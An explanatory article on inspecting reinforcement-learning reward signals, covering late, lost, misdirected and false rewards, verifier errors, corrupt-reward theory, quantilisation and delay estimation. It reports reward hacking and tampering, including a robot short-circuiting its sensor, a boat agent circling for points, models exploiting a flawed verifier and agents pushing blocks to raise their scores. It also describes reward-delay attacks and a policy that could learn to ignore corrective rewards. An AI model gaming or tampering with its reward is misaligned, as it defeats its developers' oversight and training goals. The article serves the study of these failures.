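# Reward signal inspection: detecting late, missing, misdirected or false rewards, and deciding how far to trust them

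## What a reward signal is and the four ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did. A learning process then changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward signal is the sequence of rewards over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robots, and in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Psychologists and neuroscientists use closely related mathematics to describe how people and animals learn from food, money and praise.

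Nobody shows the agent the correct action. It learns only from the reward, so a wrong value usually goes uncorrected. Reward signal inspection means checking whether a reward is late, missing, assigned to the wrong behaviour or wrong in value, and deciding how far learning should rely on it.

### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a city, and customers score each delivery in an app, 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. The robot's *state* at any moment consists of its location, its battery charge and the parcels on board. An *action* is something it can choose to do, such as turning left or ringing a doorbell. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In practice, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action.

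The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, and training aims at a policy with a high expected return. Designers often make later rewards count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 0.35 of its face value.

Many algorithms also keep a *value estimate*, a forecast of the return from a state or after an action. In the simplest case, where one reward follows each action, the algorithm subtracts the estimate from the reward to get the *prediction error*, then moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward. If the estimate for ringing the doorbell is 0.8 and the reward received is 0, the error is −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to 0.72, even if the 0 came from a bug in the app.

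A *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", leaves out the changing state. The agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, and no choice affects the rewards for later ones. A robot that only had to decide between ringing the bell and leaving the parcel on the step would face a bandit with two arms. Language-model training comes close to this. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a contextual bandit, in which each round starts with a prompt, the model's complete response counts as one action, and that response receives one reward.

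### Four faults and one zero

The *true reward* is the reward the designer intends for what the agent did. The *observed reward* is the number the learning process receives. The *reward channel* is everything between the two, including sensors, apps, grading software and the people who press the buttons. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) builds a formal model on this distinction and gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward jumps to its maximum while the house stays dirty.

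Suppose a customer is pleased with Monday's delivery, so the true reward is 1. A *delayed reward* arrives later than the learning process is set up to receive it. For example, the customer is travelling and enters the score the following week, after the policy has changed. A *suppressed reward* is due but never reaches the learning process, perhaps because the app crashed as the customer pressed send. A *misdirected reward* goes to an action, agent or output other than the one that earned it. For example, two robots came to the building that day and the app credits the 1 to the wrong one. A *false reward* goes to the right delivery but has the wrong value, as when the customer accidentally taps 0.

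If the software records a 0 until a score arrives, the robot's log will show a 0 on Monday evening in all of these cases, and also when the customer really was dissatisfied.

| What happened | This robot's log on Monday | This robot's log two weeks later | The other robot's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 1 comes next week (delayed) | 0 | 1 | no change |
| The app loses a score of 1 (suppressed) | 0 | 0 | no change |
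| A score of 1 goes to the other robot (misdirected) | 0 | 0 | one unearned 1 |
| A pleased customer taps 0 (false) | 0 | 0 | no change |
| A dissatisfied customer taps 0 (no fault) | 0 | 0 | no change |

The late score will appear if we wait, and the misdirected one may appear in the other robot's log. But the lost score, the 0 entered by mistake and the deserved 0 leave identical entries, however long we wait. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the log, such as a crash report or a phone call to the customer.

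Developers of language models face the same ambiguity. Much of the training now relies on a *verifier*, a program or model that checks an output and issues its reward, for instance by running tests on code that the model wrote. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check can fail because of the infrastructure, such as a missing software dependency or an external service that did not respond, when nothing is wrong with the code. For this reason, one system it describes keeps the return status of each command, and another discards attempts whose outcome cannot be attributed to the agent. Verifiers that run without errors also give zeros to correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. These had been rejected most often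 because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation.

Two measures describe the state of a log. *Credibility* is the probability that an observed reward matches the true reward. *Completeness* is the share of due rewards that have arrived. If the robot makes 100 deliveries and 70 scores arrive, 63 of them correct, completeness is 70% and credibility is 90%. Suppose the software then records a 0 for each of the 30 missing scores, although 24 of those customers were satisfied. The log now looks complete, but only 69 of its 100 scores match the true reward. Filling the gaps has hidden the missing scores and created a worse problem by lowering credibility from 90% to 69%.

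Delaying a reward lowers completeness temporarily, while suppressing it lowers completeness permanently. A false reward lowers credibility. A misdirected reward lowers both, because the robot that earned it doesn't receive it and another robot receives it without earning it.

### Noise and bias

More data reduces the effect of *noise* but does not remove *bias*. Noise is error that cancels out over many scores. If customers score deliveries out of five, and some scores are a star too high and equally many a star too low, the average over many deliveries approaches the right figure. Bias is error that leans one way, and it does most damage when it favours one kind of behaviour over another. If the app records a full score whenever nobody answers the door, leaving parcels on the step looks excellent. After ten thousand deliveries, the learning process's estimate of how good that behaviour is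 will be very precise but still wrong.

Scores of 0 and 1 complicate this a little, because random flips do not cancel completely. Suppose ringing the bell truly satisfies 80% of customers and leaving the parcel on the step satisfies 60%, but the app flips one score in five at random. The observed average for the bell is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and for the step it is 0.56. More data will not correct either figure, but the bell still leads, by 0.12 instead of the true 0.20. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule that errors of this kind multiply the gap by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate at which bad outputs pass and ρ⁻ is the rate at which good ones fail. As long as that factor is above zero, the ranking stays the same and the agent mostly just learns more slowly.

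*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that random and systematic verifier errors can affect training very differently. An error is random if, once the true reward is known, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it does. The researchers trained two language models on decimal sums, using a verifier they had altered to make errors. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the verifier's judgments delayed learning but barely changed final performance. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output, and the true reward fell almost to zero.

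Even a systematic error can be harmless or even helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward. In the simplest case, a response's effect on the policy is its current probability multiplied by its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces therefore changes almost nothing. A common, mediocre response that is slightly better than average can gain probability and stall progress towards a better, rarer one. An error that gives the mediocre response too low a reward can then speed up learning. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but the mechanism is a good reason not to equate the number of errors in a log with the damage they do.

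### Correct signals that look faulty

A long run of zero rewards can be accurate. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, describes language-model training as a sequence of steps. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Every reward before the last token is 0, and a reward model scores the finished response. With no discounting, the return from every token equals that final score. The zeros are correct because no reward was due before the end. Learning from such a *sparse* signal can be slow, since a single score covers hundreds of token choices, but a check of the channel would find no error. Textbooks often use "delayed reward" for any reward that comes well after the action that led to it. Delay is a fault only when the reward comes later than the learning process allows for, and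 here the algorithm waits for the end of the response.

A badly chosen goal is harder to separate from a faulty signal. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues count this as corrupted reward because they compare the observed reward with what the designers ultimately wanted. But the points counter worked correctly, so no audit of it would have found a fault. The designers had rewarded points when they wanted the agent to win races, so they needed to change the goal.

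Whether a reward is false depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi note that rewarding a right answer reached through flawed steps is correct if the goal is right answers, but a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. Whoever inspects a reward signal has to establish the goal before counting errors.

### Who does the inspecting

Developers are the obvious candidates for checking rewards, and they can look beyond the log by rerunning a test, reading the crash reports or calling the customer. They would most like a plot of true reward beside observed reward for the whole of training. Egashira and colleagues had one only because they picked a task on which exact grading takes few resources. On other tasks, developers mostly have to rely on samples.

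The learning algorithm can also inspect rewards by applying a fixed rule to each one as it arrives. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that score the same response with several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. They also describe methods that correct the update for how often a verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses. Fixed rules can check far more rewards than people could read, but they catch only the kinds of fault that somebody foresaw.

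Finally, the trained policy might inspect its own rewards. A delivery robot that ran on a language model could read its scores, notice that every customer on one street had given it 0 on the day the app went down, and disregard those scores. One danger is that such a policy could also learn to disregard the rewards that would have corrected it. The policy would also need to see its rewards, and a language model usually doesn't see them during training.

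In training, the model writes a response, separate software assigns the reward, and an update then changes the network's parameters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, describes the reward as a weight on an update direction that makes the sampled response more likely. The procedure is the same whether or not the reward is related to correctness.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and calculates each response's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct and the verifier is accurate, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 become weights of +1, +1, −1, −1. If the verifier instead rejects one of the correct responses because it gave 1/2 where the answer key has 0.5, the rewards are 1,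 0, 0, 0 and the weights are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The update then pushes against that correct response as hard as against each of the two wrong ones. If the verifier's server fails and all four responses get 0, every weight is 0 and the rewards for that prompt don't affect the update, which does less damage here than the single false zero.

The number never enters the model's input during this process. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving those dogs biscuits. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", but argues that this does not make reward the thing the agent pursues. He later added that his post concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of their environment. Other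 designs do show the agent its rewards. The agents that Everitt and colleagues analyse choose each action based on all the states and observed rewards so far, and developers can put a score into a language model's prompt. If the model isn't shown its reward, it can't doubt a false one, which still changes its parameters, and only the developers and the algorithm can check the reward during training.

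## Why rewards alone cannot show that rewards are sound

In the delivery robot's log, a lost score looked the same as a deserved 0, no matter how long anyone waited. More generally, Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent could visit every state as often as it liked and remember every reward, yet still be unable to work out from those rewards whether they were true. Their proof also helps identify what extra knowledge would let the agent tell.

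### The corrupt reward model

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of an agent's surroundings. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a *corruption function* C, which turns the true reward in a state s into the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

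All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most rooms of a house, the corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower, which short-circuits the robot's sensor, it turns every true reward into 1. A state is *corrupt* if the observed reward there differs from the true one. The agent observes its state and a reward, but not the true rewards or the corruption function. The model therefore covers false rewards whose error depends on the agent's state. It has no delays, and it can represent a suppressed reward only as the number the software records instead.

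The measure of success is *regret*, the true reward an agent misses because it doesn't know which world it is in. If the best policy would collect 900 in true reward over a thousand steps and the agent collects 600, its regret is 300, even if it observed a perfect 1,000. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret across all the worlds the agent might be in.

### Every world has a mirror image

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.9 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the kitchen reward is true and the shower has a true reward of 0. In a second possible world, each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function is different, so that the observed rewards stay the same.

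| Room | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in the original world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so any policy behaves the same way in both. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 0.9p in the original world and 0.9(1 − p) in the mirror world. These add up to 0.9, so reducing one increases the other. Splitting the time equally minimizes the worst-case regret, at 0.45 in either world, which is half the maximum possible regret of 0.9.

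For the general proof, let M be the most true reward that a policy could collect in t steps in a given world, and m the least. A policy that collects G in that world collects t − G in the mirror world, because the two true rewards at each step add up to 1. For the same reason, the best possible total in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible in the original world, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which states that no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the maximum possible regret.

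With many rooms, even half is optimistic. Suppose one room in ten is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the sensor shows the same number everywhere. Picking a room at random then gives the best guarantee, but it still earns 0.9 less on average than choosing a room worth 1.

The theorem requires that the agent cannot exclude any true reward function or any corruption function. A robot in this position cannot rule out a world in which short-circuiting a sensor in the shower is the right thing to do. We can dismiss that world as absurd because we know about showers and sensors, but the robot's rewards don't contain that knowledge.

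Similar results hold for the signals used to train language models. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any distribution of observed rewards could come from either a sound reward channel or an attacked one, and that the underlying quality could be lower by any amount in the attacked case. A strange-looking histogram of scores is therefore evidence of a problem only if we know what sound scores should look like.

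Asking people to compare two responses doesn't remove the problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing A over B as attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default, where attention is how much people attend to the difference in reward and default is a leaning that applies regardless of reward. If 73% of people choose A, the log-odds are about 1. With attention at 1, this could mean that A is better by 1 and there is no default, or that B is better by 1 and people have a default leaning of 2 towards A, perhaps because it comes first. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no number of further comparisons of the same kind could distinguish them.

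### Treating the reward as evidence

The robot in the shower seems to go wrong because it maximises the number it observes. A more sophisticated agent would use that number only as evidence of the true reward. It would assign a probability to each possible world, update those probabilities as rewards came in, and choose the action with the highest expected *true* reward. Such an agent might well find a perfect score from a shower suspicious.

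Everitt and colleagues tested this idea under conditions that ought to favour it. At most q states are corrupt, which excludes most mirror worlds, because reversing every reward in a sound world corrupts nearly every state. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely. For any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half are worth 0.5 or more. Yet Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 16) that if q is at least 2, there are sets of worlds in which the evidence-using agent does as badly as the maximiser. With n states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n per step.

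If an agent visits ten rooms and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, it may distrust the perfect score and settle in the room that shows 0.9. But that room may really be worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 may really be worth 1, while the other eight rewards are true. The agent's observations are consistent with this, even though only two rooms are corrupt and many rooms are still good. The agent would then get 0.9 less at every step than it could. Whichever room the agent prefers, its true reward could be low. Even if it prefers the room that shows 0.1, that reward may be true.

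This argument depends on the second corrupt room. If the agent's favourite were actually worth 0.1 and nothing else changed, two rooms in ten would be worth only 0.1, but the condition that good rooms are plentiful allows just one.

Theorem 16 establishes that a bad world exists, but not that such worlds are common. If the agent's initial probabilities match how often each world really occurs, no other policy does better on average. The proof also assumes that in some world the agent ends up with a single favourite room. Some very even initial probabilities would leave a tie, although Everitt and colleagues show that almost all choices meet the condition. The theorem does show that we can't count on careful reasoning about the rewards to be enough by itself.

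### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, every reading the robot gets of the shower's reward comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For instance, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask somebody what reward it should get for standing in the shower. If corruption depends on where the robot is when it receives the answer, the answer it gets in the kitchen can be accurate.

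The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where its designers have checked everything. Without a safe state, it can still learn the true reward if it can observe it from more than 2q states and at most q are corrupt. At most q readings are then wrong, and the remaining q + 1 or more are right and agree with each other. With one corrupt state, for example, three observation points are enough because at least two readings are right. If every state meets one of these conditions, the evidence-using agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

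Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two rooms, at most one of which is corrupt. The table extends their example with a case where the readings disagree. Each pair gives the rewards of rooms 1 and 2, in that order.

| What the agent can observe | Readings in room 1 | Readings in room 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
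| Both rooms, and the readings agree | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both rooms, and the readings disagree | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both rooms corrupt. When both rooms give the same pair of readings, the agent can be certain those readings are true, because any other pair of rewards would also make both rooms corrupt. But the agent was lucky that the rooms agreed, since the rule requires more than 2q observation points, or at least three here, and it has only two. When the rooms disagree about room 1, the agent cannot tell which reading to trust.

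The guarantee also doesn't cover speed in practice. The proof lets the agent move at random, and its upper limit on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For an open grid of 25 tiles and five actions, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, though an agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer.

Each condition can fail. If the designers believe that one state is corrupt but there are two, two matching errors can outvote the one true reading. Wrongly labelling a state safe is worse, because the agent will accept its reading over any number of others. A majority vote also can't correct an error that every observer shares, such as when the readings in three rooms all come from the same mistaken database. Tian and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons between scores. If an attack shifts every score by the same amount, the differences between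 them don't change, so any test based on those differences has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing.

Whether a real source of feedback qualifies depends on where its information comes from. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about good and bad behaviour could qualify, because an agent can hear them in many places. They think careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could qualify too. They are less confident about learning from what people do. If a robot misreads people's actions in one room, and their actions elsewhere reveal nothing about that room, all its evidence about the room is corrupt.

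### One checked result

A single verified reward can serve the same purpose as a safe state. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) built a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point, and a scorekeeper who reports each result. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and the history is exactly the same in both cases. Nik Khah then added an independent record of what one later round paid. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, so this one record is enough to show which change occurred. If the scorekeeper could lie occasionally, a matching record would confirm only that round's report.

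Several open-weight language models received this evidence and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when neither the buttons nor the reports had changed. These errors did not come from misreading the task, since it made none in that situation when the prompt stated the answer. Its verdicts on honest scorekeepers also depended on which of two rounds the record covered, which should have made no difference. These are older models, and Nik Khah notes that a model allowed to reason in writing might clear honest scorekeepers more often. Still, the theorems describe what an ideal reasoner could conclude from richer data, and a real model may not reach the same conclusions.

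### Feedback on an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to neural-network agents. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, and training changes only the probability of the scored action.

Suppose that working deserves a score of 1 and tampering with the score deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering receives 10 and working receives 1. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes independently of the action it asks about, picking each option half of the time. Whichever action it asks about, it has a 50% chance of tampering at that moment, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves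 the true gap of 1.

The researchers tried this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the score, so an agent could change its score by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Supervisor scores the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor scores a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
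| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the supervisor's scores, which already accounted for an action's later consequences, so the agent had no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. The remaining 6% is presumably accidental, since the decoupled agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and a real project would have to find accurate judgments elsewhere.

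The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to scores *for tampering*, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that tampering is admirable. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average score for tampering is 10p, which exceeds the score of 1 for working only when p is above 0.1. Below that level, training still favours working. This fits the researchers' suspicion that their method can tolerate such actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them.

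### Choosing at random among good options

When no second source of feedback is available, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilisation* for this purpose, as MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser chooses at random from the options that look good, instead of taking the one that looks best, as a maximiser would.

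In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Take a house with 2,000 rooms, two of them corrupt, and set δ at 0.968. If good rooms are plentiful in the sense defined above, about 63 rooms qualify. The chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 2 in 63, and any other choice is truly worth at least 0.968. The average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, and the regret at most about 0.06. A higher threshold would improve the sound rooms in the pool but shrink the pool, giving the corrupt rooms a larger share. The best compromise for n states is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives this limit:

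regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser seeks out. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could give up that 20% and choose from many winning policies.

The test of the method used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that mostly takes the action with the highest value estimate. Softmax makes actions with higher estimates more likely. The last column gives the calculated average for choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

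| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser (δ = 0.8) | Even choice, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92. Softmax chooses randomly, as the quantiliser does, but it did little better than Q-learning, so the kind of randomness matters. The quantiliser did well with four goals, although a run that settles on the corrupt tile still gets no true reward. With one goal it did badly, far worse than an even choice between two tiles would explain.

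The assumption that good states are plentiful also fails in these grids, because most tiles are worth only 0.1. If it held, the formula would guarantee an average true reward of at least 0.64. The quantiliser exceeded that with four goals but fell short with two and with one. Quantilisation works when good options outnumber corrupt ones, and an agent cannot tell from its rewards whether they do.

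The agent must also be able to stay in a good state, which is rarely possible outside simple problems. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general version that chooses among policies, but consider it far too demanding to run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a related version.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies quantilization to human demonstrations. The agent ranks them by the stated reward and imitates a random one from a top fraction, such as the top tenth. No behaviour can then become more than ten times as common as it was among the demonstrators. If the stated reward omits a harm that averages 0.02 among the demonstrators, that harm will average at most 0.2 for the quantiliser. But this guarantee requires a limit on the benefits that the stated reward omits. Without one, large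 omitted benefits in some demonstrations could offset large omitted harms in others, and the top tenth might contain only the harmful demonstrations.

Carey found that quantilisers achieved more true reward than maximisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. Plain imitation of all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilisation on two of the three, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

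Developers of language models face a similar choice when they sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger N brings better responses, but also more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward can rise and then fall as this selection gets stronger, and develops ways to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection but lowers the scores of responses that the reward model is uncertain about, because a reward model may be accurate only on typical responses.

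### Corruption that jumps

Another solution is to assume that nearby states have similar true rewards, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those around them. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may not differ by more than that distance. Some states must be sound, and each corrupt state must break this limit more badly than any sound state does.

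The detection algorithm sorts the states by how badly they break the limit, starting with the worst. It marks states as corrupt one at a time until the next state no longer conflicts with any unmarked state. Under the assumptions, it finds every corrupt state and no others. The agent then replaces each corrupt reward with the lowest value that its sound neighbours allow.

On one test grid, the true rewards fall from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corners worth 6 show a reward of 11. With distance counted in steps, each corrupt corner breaks the limit when compared with eight other cells, while a sound cell can break it only when compared with the two corrupt corners. A cell one step from a corrupt corner is worth 7, so the corner must be worth at least 6, which happens to be its exact value. An ordinary learner headed for a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48. A learner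 using the algorithm earned 64, the same as one that could observe the true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes.

The guarantee that the agent will learn the best policy also requires a best route that avoids every corrupt state. The researchers broke this condition on a second grid by placing corrupt cells on the best route. The agent still earned 64, because that route remained the best after the algorithm replaced the corrupt rewards.

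Breaking the assumption about shape does more harm. If a sensor's error grows gradually as the robot approaches the shower, no two neighbouring readings conflict and the algorithm does not detect the error. True rewards can also change abruptly. Leaving a parcel at number 12 may earn a reward of 1, while leaving it at number 14 earns 0. If the designer treats neighbouring doors as nearly the same state, the algorithm will mark the correct address as corrupt and replace its reward with a value no higher than those of the wrong doors around it.

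## Delayed rewards: telling late from never

The corrupt reward model assumes that an agent observes a reward as soon as it reaches a state. In practice, rewards often take longer. A shopper may buy a coat days after seeing an advertisement for it, and until then somebody has to judge whether a reward is still coming. That judgement depends on how long such rewards normally take and on whether good and bad results take equally long. The judgement is of little use if the learning process cannot match a late reward to the action that earned it.

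### Matching a late reward to its action

A single reward at the end of a chess game is sparse but on time, like the score for a language model's finished response. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) distinguishes this from a reward that belongs to a particular step but reaches the learning process some steps later. Liotet observes that this delay usually slows learning without changing how good the final policy is.

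That is true only if the learning process can match each reward to the action that earned it. Suppose the robot makes deliveries at steps 1, 2 and 3, and a score of 1 arrives at step 9. If the score is stamped with the time of the delivery, the software can look up what the robot did then. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) assumes this arrangement. Without a time stamp, the 1 could belong to any of the three deliveries, and the learning process may misdirect it. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) analyses an intermediate case, in which the agent is told which action a reward is for but not when it took that action. The agent can still calculate an average reward for each action, but it cannot measure the delays.

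Rewards matched to the wrong actions can ruin learning even when the delay is short. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who could delay a reward by up to eight steps or drop it, but could not change its value. The attacker targeted agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout by deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning. The algorithm assumes that each reward it receives belongs to the action just taken.

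The agents learned almost nothing. They scored close to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible result, and close to 0 in Breakout. Delaying every reward by eight steps or randomly reshuffling recent rewards did about as much damage as a more sophisticated attack. Agents that had already learned to play well also got worse when they trained on the altered rewards. In another version, the attacker tried to teach the agent to stay still when a well-trained agent would move, and succeeded far more often than random reshuffling did.

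Sarkar and colleagues then assumed a simple defence, a secure time stamp that exposes any reward arriving out of order. The attacker could still drop rewards or shift the sequence, and the Pong agents still scored about −20. Correct order is not enough because each reward must also be matched to the right action. If four deliveries earn 0, 1, 0, 0 and every reward comes one step late, the order is intact, but the third delivery gets the 1 that the second one earned. Comparing each time stamp with the time of the action, not the previous reward, should expose such a shift. Sarkar and colleagues suggest hardware that keeps rewards and states synchronised, or algorithms that depend less on exact timing, but they tested neither. Their results come from two games and one family of algorithms, so other methods may be less fragile.

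### The chance that a reward is lost

Now suppose that matching works, and that a reward which was due has not arrived after t steps. Let q be the probability, before any waiting, that a due reward gets lost. Let S(t) be the probability that a reward which does not get lost takes longer than t steps. Silence until t can come about through loss, with probability q, or through slowness, with probability (1 − q)S(t). The probability of loss, given the silence, is the first as a share of both:

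P(lost | silence until t) = q / (q + (1 − q)S(t))

Suppose q = 0.1 and delays are *exponential* with a mean of 10 steps, meaning that a reward still on its way is equally likely to arrive in the next step however long it has already taken. Then S(t) = e^(−t/10). Of 1,000 due rewards, 100 get lost. After 10 steps, about 331 of the other 900 are still on their way, so a missing reward has a 100 in 431 chance of being lost, or 23%. After 30 steps, only about 45 are still on their way, and the chance rises to 69%.

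The chance of loss is lower if long delays are more common. With S(t) = 10/(10 + t), 225 rewards are still on their way after 30 steps, so the chance of loss is 31%.

| Steps of silence | Chance of loss, exponential delays | Chance of loss, S(t) = 10/(10 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 18% |
| 30 | 69% | 31% |
| 50 | 94% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |

The two assumptions lead to similar conclusions at 10 steps and very different ones at 50. The value of waiting longer also differs between them. With exponential delays, half of the outstanding rewards arrive within the next 7 steps, no matter how long the wait has been. With the other formula, the median further wait is 10 + t, so after 30 steps without a reward it is another 40.

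Developers can estimate delays from past rewards, but only up to the length of their records. In a log that covers 30 days, a reward that takes 31 days looks the same as one that never comes. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which an action that always earns 1 but whose rewards never arrive produces the same data as an action that always earns 0.

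Purchases can come long after an advertisement. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites an analysis of records from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement and about 13% came more than two weeks after it. No single exponential curve fits both figures. If 35% of the outstanding purchases arrived every hour, fewer than one in 10,000 would be left after a day. An exponential curve fitted better once the analysis accounted for each advertisement's context, which makes sense because a mixture of quick and slow buyers has a longer tail than a uniform group. Estimating S(t) separately for different kinds of customer may therefore be a much more reliable way to tell late purchases from those that will never come than using one curve for everybody.

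Delays also vary between businesses. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) reports a Criteo data set in which most purchases came within a day but the rest were spread over 12 days. For two other companies in the same paper, the longest delays were about 22 and 18 hours. A day without a purchase would be enough to conclude that none was coming for those two companies, but not for Criteo.

### Reward omission in mice

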